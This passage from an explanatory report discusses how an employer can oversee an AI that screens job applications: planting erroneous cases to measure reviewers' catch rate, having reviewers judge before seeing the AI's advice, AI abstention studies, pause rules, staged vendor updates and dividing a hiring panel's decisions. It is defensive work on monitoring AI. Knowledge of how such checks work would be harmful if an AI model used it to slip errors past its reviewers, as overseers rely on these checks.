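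The employer can also use the estimated catch rate to work out roughly how many errors the AI made on the real applications, without reading the 970 files that reviewers approved. If reviewers catch about 30% of errors, and a check of their overrides shows that they corrected 12 real ones, the AI probably made about 12 ÷ 0.30 = 40. Given the margin of error in the catch rate, the number could be anywhere from about 31 to 57.

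If the planted recommendations are obviously wrong, such as hiring a driver who has no licence, the reviewers will look better than they are. The best cases to plant are errors that the AI really made and that someone discovered later. Planting too many at once may also distort the result, because reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert than usual. Adding 100 wrong recommendations to 1,000 files would raise the share of errors from 4% to about 13%, while adding 10 would raise it only to about 5%.

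This kind of testing can feel like a trap, so the employer should tell reviewers that it plants cases and use the results to judge the review process, not to punish individuals. It should also remove the planted files before they affect a real applicant. Some planted cases should contain correct recommendations, because otherwise reviewers could score 100% by rejecting any recommendation that seems a little unusual.

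Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting cases measures the catch rate but doesn't necessarily raise it, so an employer that finds a rate of 30% still needs a way to improve it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can help them notice errors. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's tendency to accept an answer quickly. The second design delayed the AI's advice, and the third showed it only if people asked. In the experiment, which Green cites and which had 199 participants, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing advice and an explanation.

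The designs reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than those who don't. An employer that lets its reviewers choose the most pleasant interface may therefore lose the protection against overreliance, especially for the people who need it most.

Later evidence shows that judging first can also make people reject good advice. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues used also tended to keep their first answers, right or wrong. Judging first therefore makes sense when missed AI errors are the main worry, but not when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer.

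Having reviewers judge all 1,000 applications before they see the AI's answers also takes a lot of time, because they do the whole job without AI. The employer could instead hide the AI's answers on a random 100. Reviewers would get practice at judging unaided, and the employer would see how often they and the AI disagree. But those 100 would contain only about four of the AI's 40 errors, so the employer would still need another way to catch the rest.

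### AI that sometimes withholds its advice

An AI that can estimate its chance of being wrong on each case could help reviewers find the cases that need their judgement. Suppose it gives no recommendation on the 100 applications with the highest estimated chance of error, and would have been wrong about 25 of them. If reviewers judge those 100 and are right 85% of the time, they make 15 errors. The AI's other 900 recommendations contain 15 errors, so the total falls from 40 to 30.

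The gain depends on the AI choosing the right cases. If it withheld advice on 100 applications chosen at random, reviewers would make 15 errors on them where the AI would have made about four, and total errors would rise to 51. People also have to be right on more than 75% of the hard cases to improve on the AI, and they often find the same cases hard as AI does.

Withholding advice can also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people recruited online. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each question had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response, and could then change their answer, but they were never told whether they were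 right.

The AI gave one group advice every time. For the other group, it showed "No advice available" on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two questions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

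| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financial experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts accepted more advice if the AI had sometimes been silent. The other participants accepted slightly less, but that drop could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was reliable (*p* = 0.016). Actual accuracy on the questions did not explain it, so it depended on how expert people believed they were.

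The AI's silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it created new trust. When self-rated experts had started with a wrong answer and the AI always advised, their acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later, even though the advice was always good. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion wears confident people out. Self-rated experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

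The main limitation for an employer worried about uncaught errors is that the AI never gave bad advice. The experiment shows that silence can make confident people more receptive, but it did not test whether they would also accept more wrong advice. Silence might help experienced recruiters who reject too many good recommendations, but recruiters who already accept nearly everything need something else. The session lasted about 15 minutes and participants were not finance professionals, so the effect might fade or grow over months of real work.

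### What the organisation has to provide

A well-designed screen won't help a reviewer who has no time to read it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interfaces second. Most of the organisational measures experts recommend are plausible, but they have much less evidence behind them than the findings of the experiments above.

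| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner with power to stop the system | Nobody acts on a known fault | Untested |
| Protection for people who override | Reviewers fear their managers' reaction | The Polish case; no controlled test |
| Enough time for review | Reviewers skim | The Polish case; effect on the catch rate untested |
| Staged vendor updates | A faulty update reaches every applicant | Untested in hiring |
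| Audit and exit rights | The buyer depends on the vendor's word | Untested |
| Regular practice without the AI | Reviewers lose the skill to check | Doctors may lose skill; the remedy is untested |

A named owner is useful only if she can pause the AI without first getting permission from whoever promised the savings, and has somewhere to send the applications in the meantime. If pausing it would leave 1,000 people without an answer, she will probably let it run. Agreeing in advance on when to pause makes the decision easier. For example, the rule might be to pause the AI if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors for two months in a row, or if an update makes it reject many more older applicants.

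Time for review is mostly a budget decision. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying, of bans on Gmail accounts, that human overseers "are on a tight schedule". An employer that allows 25 hours for 1,000 applications has chosen a 90-second review of each, whatever its written policy. It could instead spend six minutes on each of 250 files, such as the 100 on which the AI withheld its advice and 150 chosen at random from its rejections. Most applicants would then get no human review, but reviewers would have a real chance of finding errors in the files they read.

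This divides people's work in the way *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. It distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor and step in, and people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall results. People approve individual decisions only in cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. The arrangement addresses a complaint by the management writer Jurgen Appelo, reported in People Managing People, that compulsory human checkpoints slow everything to the pace of the slowest person.

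Vendor updates need similar caution. Suppose a faulty update would double the AI's errors from 40 to 80 per 1,000 applications. The employer could first use the update on 100 applications, score them with the old version too, and have someone examine every case where the two disagree. If this review happens before the employer uses the update on the rest, the fault would cause about four extra errors instead of 40. Only about half of the UK financial firms surveyed monitor their AI continuously, so many buyers would probably need new routines to do this.

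The employer can't roll out an update in stages if the vendor installs it without warning, so it needs the right to be told in advance and to keep the old version for a while. Audit rights should let it run planted applications through the system and see the records behind disputed decisions. Exit rights should let it take its data in a usable form and give it enough time to move. A small employer may not get these terms alone, but it could ask for them together with other employers or choose a vendor that offers them to every customer.

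Practice without the AI is easiest to arrange as part of normal work, as with the 100 files that reviewers assess without seeing its answer. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that skills may fade within months, but it doesn't show how much practice would preserve them. Organisations could also pay a bonus for independent work, though some people would claim it after copying the AI's answer.

### Dividing the hiring panel's decisions

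For the five-person panel, these considerations suggest a different division of work at each stage.

| Decision | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the job requires and how much each quality counts | The panel, before anyone applies | People disagree about values |
| Whether an applicant holds the required licence | The AI, with a chance for the applicant to correct it | The question has a factual answer |
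| Who reaches the shortlist | The AI under the panel's criteria, except where it is unsure | Reading 200 files takes too long, but errors stay hidden |
| Who gets the job | The panel, voting before it sees the AI's ranking | The panel has met the candidates |
| Whether a rejected applicant has a valid complaint | A person outside the panel who can reinstate the applicant | The panel may defend its own decision |
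| Whether to pause the AI or accept an update | The named owner | The panel sees only one vacancy |

The AI could still help with the process during the panel's meeting, such as by reminding members to hear from everyone. The panel would see the AI's ranking only after voting, and if the two disagreed, members could look at a candidate again.

The shortlist needs the most protection, because otherwise the AI would do most of the narrowing without anyone seeing it. Suppose the AI marks 20 of the 200 applications as uncertain, and panel members read those plus 20 chosen at random from its rejections. At six minutes per file, this takes four hours in total, or 48 minutes for each of the five members.

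The random sample would reveal a widespread fault but probably not a rare one. With 20 applications marked as uncertain and five on the shortlist, the AI rejects 175. If it had wrongly rejected 20 of those, a random sample of 20 files would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If it had wrongly rejected only two, the chance would be about 20%. The employer should therefore look for rare faults, which it can do by combining the samples from many vacancies and testing the AI with planted applications.

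Applicants can find some of the remaining errors themselves if the employer tells them the main reason for their rejection and how to challenge it. If 10 applicants complain and each complaint takes 15 minutes, handling them takes two and a half hours. An employer that can't spare this time, or the panel's four hours, should treat the rejections as the AI's decisions and give applicants the explanation and human review that the law requires for automated decisions.
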